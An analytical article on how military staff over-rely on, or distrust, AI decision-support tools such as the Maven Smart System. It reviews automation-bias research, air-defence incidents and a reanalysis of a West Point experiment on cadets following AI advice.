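# Human advisers and over-reliance on AI in military command decisions

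## How AI tools and advisers fit into a command staff

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives a commander or staff assessments, targets or options, leaving the decision to a person. Armed forces have used computers in this role for decades, such as to pick out aircraft in air-defence data, but the older programs followed fixed rules and returned the same answer to the same input. Newer ones use machine learning to extract statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and even specialists often struggle to trace how an input led to an output. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) sort military uses into situational awareness (where are the enemy's vehicles?), planning (which unit should strike which target?) and prediction (will this plan work?). They advise extra scepticism about prediction because human behaviour in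 war follows no well-understood laws and there is little good data on it.

Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, use the word "support" because it is the standard term, but they do not assume that the software strengthens human judgement, and they point to cases where it seems to have weakened it. US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover decision support tools. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, think this gap rests on the mistaken presumption that software which only shapes a decision leaves the human part of it intact.

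### The Maven Smart System

The US military's main platform of this kind is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to use computer vision (software that recognises objects in images) on drone video that nobody had time to watch.

Maven now takes in far more than drone video. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and the number has grown since. The sources include satellite images, radar, intercepted communications and documents. The user sees one map, and the same interface shows the positions of friendly forces, information about civilian populations, and live video with possible targets in yellow boxes. A user can select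 a detected object, compare the aircraft or launchers that could hit it by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that this work used to take eight or nine separate systems, and people had to move detections between them by hand.

A large language model runs on top of these tools. Staff can question it in ordinary English, and it can summarise reports, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft courses of action. The model was Anthropic's Claude through the opening of the 2026 Iran war. The Pentagon has since fallen out with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use and has signed agreements with other AI companies. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a history of the project, says in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, that the language models speed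 up the steps between a detection and a decision but do not find targets in the imagery.

### The advisers

An embedded adviser is a specialist who works inside a command's staff and advises on decisions without having the power to take them.

A legal adviser is a military or civilian lawyer who advises the commander on the law of armed conflict. The lawyer assesses whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain.

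A civilian-harm adviser maps where civilians live and gather, checks proposed targets against that map, and studies past strikes that harmed civilians. The adviser asks more practical questions than the lawyer does, such as who is in the building at this hour and how the staff knows.

An intelligence adviser comments on how old the evidence is, whether two reports come from the same source, and what else could explain an image. The intelligence section already does much of this work, so the adviser is often an experienced analyst.

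An AI or data specialist knows what data went into the software and where it tends to fail. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which did much of the early work on Maven, had an "AI fires officer" (Probasco, 2024, *Building the Tech Coalition*); "fires" covers artillery, missiles and bombs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a Responsible AI Officer for military units, who would record the tool's failures and teach colleagues its limits.

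These advisers can object to a strike, but the commander decides and can approve it anyway. It is also unclear how much the newest of them will challenge the use of AI. Bateman and Manson mention a Pentagon promise that every commander will get "an AI person", but that promise was part of a drive to adopt AI faster.

### One target, from sensor to approval

The Joint Chiefs of Staff teach targeting as a cycle that starts with the commander's objectives and runs through target development, analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision, execution and assessment. In a hypothetical case, a drone films a long truck, possibly a missile launcher, under netting beside a warehouse.

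The commander and the plans staff make part of the decision before the film is recorded. They have already settled that missile launchers matter in this campaign, and under what restrictions units may strike them. Software is of little use at this stage, but lawyers and civilian-harm advisers can contribute a good deal, and they will probably not get a calmer time to do it.

In the next step, detection, computer vision draws a box around the truck, and an intelligence analyst confirms or rejects the label. The software adds coverage. CSIS cites an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its imagery, so without the software, quite likely no one would look at this truck. The AI specialist may speak at this step, because netting, snow or an unfamiliar type of vehicle can make a model less accurate. Probasco recounts that soldiers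 in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed this problem when the weather changed and got the developers to adjust the algorithm.

Analysts next build a file on what the truck is, who uses it and what it does for the enemy. The software combines intercepts, older images and perhaps social media posts from people nearby. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's worked example, the output is a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the damage to civilians and their property. An intelligence adviser can ask whether the sources are independent. But the ranking already matters a great deal, because a busy staff will look closely at the third target and may never reach the three-hundredth.

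Once someone nominates the truck as a target, it goes through two checks that outsiders often confuse. In vetting, intelligence analysts check the intelligence behind a proposed target before anyone approves it. In validation, staff check whether a strike would be lawful and serve the commander's aims, and legal and civilian-harm advisers give most of their input at this stage. The Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology* puts vetting first, then validation, then listing and prioritisation, and has staff put anything with restrictions on a separate list. The software helps by putting the file, the map and the restrictions on one screen, but an out-of-date entry then reaches every screen too (old US maps apparently did not show that a building in Minab, Iran, had become a school). AI is also not the only cause of haste. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI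 3370.01B* (2016) already set a timeframe for "expedited" vetting.

The operations staff and its fires specialists now match a weapon to the target, and Maven can propose and rank the options. Suppose the truck is about to leave. In the scenario from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, the analyst asks for new options using only aircraft already overhead. The software returns an option with a larger blast radius and a revised damage estimate, and the targeting officer, the commander and the military lawyer weigh the risk of losing the target against the added risk to civilians. A civilian-harm adviser in the room could ask what assumptions about people inside the warehouse went into the estimate.

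In the final step, the software passes the request up the chain of command, and the commander, or an officer with delegated authority, approves or rejects it. An adviser who has kept quiet has one more chance to speak up, but the value of that chance depends on how much time there is. Breaking Defense (2025) quoted the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which ran Maven's computer vision, saying that one targeting cell had cut the time between sensing and engagement from hours to minutes in an exercise. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) covered a congressional hearing at which the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told lawmakers that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Her point was that the person pressing it may lack the time, the information or the ability to challenge what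 is on the screen.

### How widely the US uses Maven, and how accurate it is

In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that the head of Central Command more modestly described it as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. After 38 days the total had passed 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) quotes a Pentagon official who said Maven had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 in September. A month later the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026).

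These figures show that the tool is widely used, but they are much weaker evidence of what it contributed. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's figures for capacity, about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. The actual pace of strikes was far below 5,000 a day, so something other than the software's speed presumably limited it. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) found the exact use of Maven in Iran unclear, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss Maven's performance with Al-Monitor (2026).

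Much of the enthusiasm comes from an older comparison. In exercises that Probasco studied in 2023 and early 2024, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the most efficient targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. This finding concerns efficiency in exercises and doesn't show how many of the targets were the right ones. The smaller staff also affects how much checking each person can do. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 divided them evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

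Public evidence on Maven's accuracy is limited and mostly old. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, notes that Maven's detections were wrong more than half the time in its first deployments. In test results made public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Developers have retrained the models many times since then, so the 60 percent figure does not describe Maven's current accuracy. Newer figures are hard to find. In Defense One (2025), the NGA's director reported that the delay before the software detects an object had fallen by 80 percent, partly because of better models, but gave no figure for accuracy. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven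 had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but the military keeps secret how many strikes the software aided, which makes it hard to show an effect in either direction.

Even a good current figure for a model's accuracy would be only part of the answer, because the staff can still misjudge what a truck is for after the model has correctly identified it.

### Trust, error and over-reliance

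Research on how people use automated advice has its own vocabulary, and the later sections depend on it.

| Term | Meaning | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Following a tool's output more than its accuracy in that situation justifies | A staff accepts detections in snow as readily as in clear desert, though the model does far worse in snow |
| Automation bias | The tendency to let an automated output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence | An analyst reads "launcher, 92%" and skips the older images of the same yard |
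| Commission error | Acting on wrong advice from a machine | A commander approves a strike on a fuel tanker that carries the label "launcher" |
| Omission error | Missing a problem because the machine did not flag it | No warning appears, so nobody notices the clinic next door |
| Algorithm aversion | Rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgement | After one false alarm, an officer ignores the next fifty alerts, most of them correct |
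| Calibrated trust | Trust that rises and falls with how accurate the tool is | A cell acts quickly on ship detections in open sea and double-checks every detection in a city |

Over-reliance has causes besides automation bias. For example, an analyst with only 72 seconds may follow the screen despite doubting it. People can also rely on AI too little. *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026), an essay by an officer with Pentagon staff experience, lists both distrust of valid machine outputs and surrender to automation bias under stress as failures.

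Real incidents are harder to classify than invented ones. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human watchers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports a survivor's account that he and the two friends killed beside him were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected his claim. If he is right, the attack looks partly like a commission error, but the vehicle Maven detected was real, and it is unclear whether the software or people judged it hostile.

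How often people agree with an AI tool does not show whether they over-rely on it. Suppose an analyst accepts 95 detections out of 100. If 95 were correct and the analyst rejected exactly the five wrong ones, the analyst's trust was as well calibrated as it could be. If only 60 were correct, at least 35 of the accepted detections were wrong. To distinguish these cases, an evaluator needs to know how accurate the tool was in those conditions and whether the analyst agreed less often when it was wrong. The evaluator also needs to know what the analyst could have found out. If no available evidence would have exposed a mistake, the tool failed, but the analyst may have trusted it no more than its record justified.

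In the best-known anecdote about Maven, an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first told Manson of approving the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." That alone could reflect a bad habit or a very good model. More worryingly, according to GZERO Media's account, the officer could see little of why the machine had flagged each target, and so had little basis for telling a good detection from a bad one.

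Do experiments and recent wars show that commanders and their staffs trust these outputs more than they should? If so, can lawyers, civilian-harm specialists, AI officers and other advisers inside the command correct that by challenging a decision or changing how the tool behaves?

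## Why people defer to machine advice, and when they do not

Much of what psychologists know about automation bias comes from aircraft cockpits, where computers took over routine monitoring decades ago. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment comparing people who had an automated aid with people who did the same job without one.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle on target, watched four gauges for readings in the red zone, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this half that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right.

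The flights contained 100 events that required a response. The aid gave no prompt for six of them and recommended the wrong action for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without a prompt (41 percent), compared with 0.18 (3 percent) for students without the aid. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations (65 percent), although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

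The result for missed events is more solid than the 65 percent figure, because both groups faced the same events. The 65 percent figure has no comparison group, since students without the aid could not receive a wrong recommendation. The aided students did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for the unaided students. An airline that looked only at these totals would have bought the aid, perhaps rightly, without noticing that its pilots had become much worse at spotting events the aid missed.

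Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a false message warned of an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, although the experimenters had reminded them before the flight of five other signs of a fire. Afterwards, the pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to go on. *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making* (French and Lindsay, 2022) describes a small NASA study from 1992 in which a checklist wrongly told crews to shut down the less damaged of two engines. Three-quarters of the crews with an automatic checklist did so, compared with a quarter of those with a paper one. Audiotapes showed that the crews with the automatic checklist discussed much less information before they acted.

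### What makes people follow the screen

Skitka's main explanation is that people defer to save effort, because working out another answer feels like wasted labour once one is on the screen. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, point out that this covers only some cases. They call automation bias "weak" when people never look at the evidence against the machine, and "strong" when they look at it and follow the machine anyway. A reminder to check the older images may help an analyst who skipped them, but it won't help one who has studied them and still defers to the label.

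In a headquarters, staff are probably most tempted to save effort when the software recommends an action. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2010 review that found more bias with specific recommendations than with aids that only support analysis. A recommendation such as "Strike with this aircraft" leaves staff less to think about than a folder of images does. The temptation should be weaker if analysts write down their own reading before they see the software's label, although this gives up some of the speed the command bought the software for.

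People also check less when checking takes more work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to review AI-suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. When participants had to supply the right figure for every error they flagged, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. This extra work was far less than a targeting cell faces. An analyst who doubts a detection may have to request another drone pass, phone a different agency and write a justification, while accepting it takes one click. A command could narrow that gap by also requiring a few lines of reasoning to confirm a target, or by putting the older images one click away.

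People are more prone to automation bias when a machine's answer is hard to check. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, screened 890 papers, kept 40, and found the bias even when people had only one task. Researchers had thought it arose only when people juggled several, as pilots do. The single tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the machine's answer was hard to verify. Deciding what a truck under netting is for looks a lot like diagnosis. Lyell and Coiera also concluded that the bias is associated with mental load, but this conclusion is less secure. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment with 120 medical students, Lyell and other colleagues found that neither harder cases nor interruptions changed the number of errors that the software caused.

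Another explanation is that people think the machine's advice is better than their own judgment. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which players judged from a stranger's record whether the stranger would cooperate with them. Among players who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6 percent took the risk without advice, and 44 percent took it with advice labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect.

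Belief in the machine can't fully explain deference, though, because Skitka's students underrated their aid. They estimated its accuracy at about 82 percent, when it was actually 94 percent, and still followed most of its wrong recommendations. Jovchevski and colleagues report a way to reconcile the findings from Skitka's earlier work. Belief in computers strongly predicted obedience when the contrary evidence was in plain view, while attention and effort mattered more when the evidence was hard to get. If this holds in a headquarters, saving effort would be the bigger problem for the analyst who builds the file, and belief would matter more for the commander, who sees the file, the map and the recommendation together.

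Belief in an AI tool grows when a commander praises it in public or a vendor first demonstrates it on easy images. Beck and colleagues cite research showing that people rely on a system more, and make more errors, if they see its strengths before its weaknesses. Belief weakens when staff have seen the tool fail, as soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps did when the weather changed.

Responsibility also matters. After the flights, Skitka asked the aided students whether the aid had let them "off-load responsibility". Those who agreed more strongly had followed more of the wrong recommendations (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more of the unannounced events (0.44). The analysis covered only 39 students, and they were asked afterwards, so their answers may partly be excuses. But the result fits social loafing, the habit of trying less hard in a group. Aviation Today extends the idea to cockpits,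 saying that people also try less hard when their teammate is a computer.

Many people in a headquarters handle each target, so each can assume that somebody else checked it properly. Career incentives also encourage deference. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted the software that predicts reoffending but preferred to use it because it lowered their professional risk. Similarly, a targeting officer who overrules the software and misses a missile launcher has to explain the decision alone, while one who follows it into a mistake can blame the software. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count such calculated deference as automation bias, but it is still over-reliance, and teaching officers about psychology won't cure it. It would probably help more if one named person had to sign for each check, and if the commander treated a reasonable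 rejection that turned out wrong as an ordinary error.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI and with and without a time limit. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own reading in favour of the AI's. Switching improved 29 estimates and worsened 38. The time limit did not make the harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting errors considerably larger. These numbers are small, and *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) cites other research that, by its account, found automation bias particularly marked under time pressure and in ambiguous or uncommon cases, which are plentiful in war.

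With only 72 seconds per decision, the analyst may have no time to check the tool's advice. Jovchevski and colleagues would not call the resulting errors automation bias, since the analyst could not practically have obtained the contrary evidence. Following a good tool may then be the analyst's best option, and the useful change would be to allow more time or assign fewer targets.

### Why a more accurate tool can let more errors through

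The less often people have seen a tool fail, the less closely they watch it. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 paper, users are least likely to catch errors when a system has been generally reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. Making a tool more reliable therefore reduces the number of errors it produces, but also the share of them that its users catch. If that share falls far enough, more errors go uncaught than before.

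Suppose an analyst reviews 50 detections per shift, and therefore 1,000 in 20 shifts. The catch rates below are invented, to show the arithmetic.

| Tool's accuracy | Wrong detections per 1,000 | How often the analyst meets one | Share caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | Five per shift | 90% | 10 |
| 98% | 20 | One per shift | 25% | 15 |
| 99.8% | 2 | One every ten shifts | 0% | 2 |

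An analyst using a tool that is right 90 percent of the time finds something wrong several times a day and keeps looking. If the tool is right 98 percent of the time, 49 checks out of 50 turn up nothing and checking starts to feel pointless. The analyst then misses more errors in total, even though the more accurate tool makes a fifth as many.

If a tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases and its users catch a share *c* of those errors, the share of all cases that end as uncaught errors is *e* × (1 − *c*). Between the first two rows, *e* falls by a factor of 5, from 10 percent to 2 percent, but the share of errors that go uncaught, 1 − *c*, rises by a factor of 7.5, from 10 percent to 75 percent. Uncaught errors as a share of all cases therefore rise by half. To do no worse than with the old tool, the analyst would have to catch at least half of the new tool's errors.

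The paradox no longer holds in the last row, where the tool is 99.8 percent accurate. The analyst catches nothing, but only two errors get through. The danger is in the middle range, where a tool is accurate enough to make its users less vigilant but still wrong fairly often. A command may also respond to better software by processing more targets. If it runs 5,000 detections through the 98 percent tool and the analyst catches the same share of errors, 75 errors get through.

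Analysts also carry their habits from one setting to another. After weeks over open desert, where the tool is almost always right, they may check just as little over a city, where it may be wrong far more often. After a failure, they may overcorrect. Beck and colleagues cite a well-known 2015 finding that people who see an algorithm err tend to turn against it, even when it outperforms humans overall. When failures are rare, staff can therefore be inattentive for weeks and then, after one embarrassing mistake, refuse to use a tool that is still better than they are.

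### Language models and other current AI

Most of the classic experiments used simple alarms and checklists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, concludes that the bias towards machine advice persists with newer tools, and that its size varies with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. It also cites a study in which clinicians were 6 percent worse at detecting tumours without AI three months after they began working with it. If image analysts lose skill in the same way, they would become worse at catching the software's mistakes even when they try.

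Language models give reasons as well as an answer. A detection system that draws a yellow box around a truck leaves the analyst to work out why the truck might be a launcher. A language model also writes the explanation, which can read just as well when it is wrong. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a trial in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work easier, even in cases where they started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. A staff officer's view that an AI summary "made sense" is therefore poor evidence that the summary was right.

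*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used a language model showed significant automation bias in diagnosis. The medical newsletter AI-Rx gives figures for what appears to be the same trial. Physicians who received ChatGPT suggestions with errors planted in three of six cases scored 73.3 percent, while those who received error-free suggestions scored 84.9 percent. All of them had some training in AI and were free to ignore the suggestions. The newsletter attributes the gap to AI exposure, but both groups received AI suggestions, so the gap reflects the difference between bad advice and good advice. It does not show whether the first group would have scored higher with no advice.

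Bengio and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both their texts and their own opinions moved towards the views it suggested. This matters in a headquarters where a model drafts the courses of action, because an officer who edits the draft may come to believe that the plan was largely their own idea, and people seldom check the machine's contribution to an idea they consider theirs.

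### Two air-defence disasters

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The system had classified the friendly aircraft as enemy missiles. Its operators could veto an engagement but did not, which French and Lindsay, following the writer Peter Singer, attribute to a belief that the computer's judgement was quicker and better than their own. Jovchevski and colleagues add that the operators had already noticed that some displays were incorrect. This prior knowledge makes the incident a stronger case of over-reliance than a surprise failure would be, although a crew that believes a missile is coming has very little time to investigate.

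Fifteen years earlier, on 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Writers on automation often treat this as the same mistake. In French and Lindsay's account, the ship's Aegis system misidentified the airliner as an F-14 fighter, and nobody in the command crew of eighteen disagreed with the computer, even though the plane was sending civilian signals.

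The US Navy's own investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The ship's data tapes showed that Aegis had correctly tracked the plane as climbing on a normal commercial route, and that the plane was sending a civilian identification code. But crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats at the time, and the investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort the data. Recorded data is better evidence than a later retelling, so the Vincennes is more plausibly a case of people disregarding correct information from a machine.

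A standing order to distrust the computer would have helped the Patriot crews, but it would have given the Vincennes crew one more reason to ignore the altitude readings that could have saved the airliner. The Patriot operators had noticed faulty displays and needed to trust the system's classification less because of them. The Vincennes crew needed to check their fear of an attack against the aircraft's recorded track.

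In Beck and colleagues' study, participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate. Their doubt led them to look up the right answer in a table they had. Without such a table, a person who rejects the machine's advice has to rely on their own judgement, which may be worse, so these results do not support suspicion of AI in general.

### People err without machines too

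Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes how F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches them from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle for a safe climb, and manual correction makes a crash more likely. Under the Navy's manual, the pilot should "attempt to remain out of the loop" but monitor the launch closely. Kahn concludes that simply placing a human in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. Her example favours automation, however, because engineers understand the physics of a launch and can test it thousands of times. Nobody can test in this way whether a family is inside a warehouse.

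Unaided human judgement about whom to shoot is also fallible. French and Lindsay describe a video game in which players had to decide very quickly whether a man was holding a gun or something harmless, such as a phone. Players were more likely to see a gun that wasn't there when the man was Black, and Black players showed a similar bias. French and Lindsay use this to warn that programmers can build their own prejudices into software. The result is an equally good reason not to treat human judgement as the safe alternative. In test results published in 2024, human analysts outscored Maven but still got 16 percent of objects wrong.

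Whether a headquarters should use a tool therefore depends on how often its staff err with it and without it. Staff can make fewer errors with the tool even when they show clear automation bias. Skitka's aided students missed far more of the events the aid did not announce, but still did better overall. In the prescribing experiment, wrong alerts caused errors, but correct alerts greatly reduced the number of errors. An adviser who shows that officers sometimes follow bad recommendations has found a real problem, but has not shown that the command would do better without the software.

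Error totals can hide differences in severity that matter in targeting. Striking an occupied clinic is much worse than missing a truck, so a tool that prevents ten missed trucks but causes one such strike is not an improvement. Errors made with a machine also tend to repeat. Beck and colleagues cite research on text labelling in which people who corrected a machine's suggestions made more systematic errors, while those who worked alone made more random ones. A tired analyst may mistake a fuel tanker for a launcher once, but a model that makes this error can mislabel every tanker of that type in the theatre. If ten analysts accept the label, their agreement will look like ten independent confirmations. To check whether analysts are repeating a model's errors, a command would need to have some of them judge a sample of images without seeing the label, then compare their errors with those of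 colleagues who saw it.

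## What experiments on military personnel have found

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students, doctors or office workers, and soldiers could plausibly do either worse or better. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives reasons for both possibilities. Officers under pressure to decide fast may rely on any machine that is supposed to be accurate. But they also expect to use such machines in combat, which gives them a strong reason to learn where the machines fail.

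### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 the researchers invited 529 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains future US Army officers, to an online experiment for a very small amount of course credit, and 236 completed it. All were taking a compulsory course in international relations, so the sample was not limited to engineers. The comparison group was the 702 respondents to a 2022 public survey in nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

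Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile based on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. Participants did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In the first five real rounds, the "easy" ones, they could see enough to work out the answer. In the harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

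After giving a first answer, participants received advice from a "team member" and could keep or change their answer. The screen described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and said that it had either "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or was still being tested and trained. In about one round in nine, participants got no advice and could not change their answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right, so the adviser described as extensively tested was no more accurate than the other.

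In the easy rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians. Kahn and colleagues also estimated the rates with a statistical model that covered only rounds with wrong AI advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for civilians (15.0 to 21.3).

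The cadets changed their answer in 8.5 percent of rounds when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when they were told testing was unfinished. Whether the adviser was an AI (6.5 percent) or a human (6.1 percent) made little difference. The civilians changed their answers more often, and neither the testing nor the type of adviser made a significant difference to them. These comparisons are more reliable than the rates themselves, because the overall switching rates in the paper's summary tables are about twice as high as those in its text, with no explanation.

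The cadets adjusted their trust in the adviser based on its testing label, which was the only information they had about its reliability. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which is partly fair. But the label was uninformative, because both kinds of adviser were right about half the time. In a headquarters, such a claim about accuracy may come from the company that sells the software.

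### What to divide by

Nearly all of the rise from 3.9 to 8.3 percent comes from a change in the denominator rather than from statistical adjustment. When there are only two possible answers, every trial with advice falls into one of four situations.

| | Advice is wrong | Advice is right |
|---|---|---|
| **First answer is right** | Advice contradicts the participant, who makes a commission error by switching | Advice agrees, and there is no reason to switch |
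| **First answer is wrong** | Advice agrees, and both are wrong | Advice contradicts the participant, who misses a correction by not switching |

Only two of these situations reveal anything about how a person handles a disagreement with the machine. They give two rates, and a third measure shows whether the advice helped overall:

- Rate of following wrong advice = switches from a right answer to a wrong one ÷ trials with a right first answer and wrong advice
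- Rate of refusing right advice = wrong first answers kept ÷ trials with a wrong first answer and right advice
- Net effect on accuracy = (errors corrected − errors introduced) ÷ all trials with advice

Suppose a participant's first answer is right in a share *a* of trials, and the advice is right in half of them. The advice then contradicts the participant in ½*a* + ½(1 − *a*) = ½ of the trials, whatever the value of *a*.

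This makes it possible to check which trials the researchers counted. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, there should have been about 524 easy trials with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues report 516. They write that they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but that would have left about 262. The civilians' numbers show the same pattern, with 1,560 trials expected, 1,592 reported, and only about 780 if the researchers had dropped those in which the AI agreed. The paper's appendix gives no rule for which trials counted. The 3.9 and 9.0 percent figures are therefore almost certainly shares of all easy trials with AI advice, including the half in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone.

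The number of errors stays the same in each row below, and only the denominator changes.

| Errors divided by | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All easy trials with AI advice | 20 of 516 = 3.9% | 143 of 1,592 = 9.0% |
| Those with wrong advice (about half) | 20 of 258 = 7.8% | 143 of 796 = 18.0% |
| Those with wrong advice and a right first answer (estimated) | 20 of 199 = 10% | 143 of 414 = 35% |

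The second row nearly matches the adjusted rates of 8.3 and 18.2 percent, so the adjustments changed little. The third row comes closest to showing how often officers give up a right answer because a machine disagrees, which is what a commander would want to know. It is also the least certain, because it uses practice scores (77 percent right for cadets, 52 percent for civilians) to estimate how often first answers were right in the timed rounds.

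A practice score of 52 percent on a question with two answers is barely better than guessing. People who are guessing lose nothing by following advice that is right half the time, so the civilians' 35 percent may partly reflect how little they could tell about the aircraft. Practice scores did not significantly predict errors in the researchers' model, which is some evidence against this explanation, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. Over-reliance doesn't fully explain the cadets' 10 percent either, because a cadet who is right 77 percent of the time and believes that an extensively tested aid is right 95 percent of the time has good reason to follow it when unsure.

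The paper's figures for algorithm aversion have a bigger problem. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 229 of the 516 trials (44.4 percent) and civilians in 718 of 1,592 (45.1 percent). They conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, and that cadets were no better than civilians in this respect.

But a cadet can reject a correction only after making a mistake. If the cadets' first answers were right 77 percent of the time, correct advice contradicted them in only about 516 × ½ × 0.23 = 59 trials. Even if they had guessed every time, the number would have been about 129. The reported 229 must therefore include many trials in which the cadet was right, the AI gave the same answer, and the cadet kept it. This would also explain why the two groups look so alike. Half of the advice was right and most people kept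 their first answer, so both figures come out a little under 50 percent.

If 229 is the number of trials in which cadets got right advice and did not switch, they switched to a right answer about 258 − 229 = 29 times and would have refused about half of the 59 corrections offered. By the same arithmetic, the civilians accepted about 78 of 382 corrections and would have refused about 80 percent. On these numbers, the cadets handled both good and bad advice better than the civilians, contrary to the paper's conclusion. The estimates depend on practice scores and assume an even split between right and wrong advice, so they don't establish that the cadets were better. But the claim that the two groups were equally averse isn't well supported either.

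By the same estimates, advice corrected 29 of the cadets' errors and introduced 20 new ones. This net gain, about 2 percent of trials, could easily be due to chance. For the civilians, advice corrected 78 errors and introduced 143, a net loss of about 4 percent of trials.

### How far the cadets' results reach

The cadets were students, about 23 years old, who spent a few seconds classifying each drawing of an aircraft, with nothing at stake. Their task was very different from a general's decision to approve a strike. Kahn and colleagues defend the sample by arguing that many of the Army's future leaders come from West Point, but the officers who approve targets today have decades of experience that could have made them either warier or more complacent.

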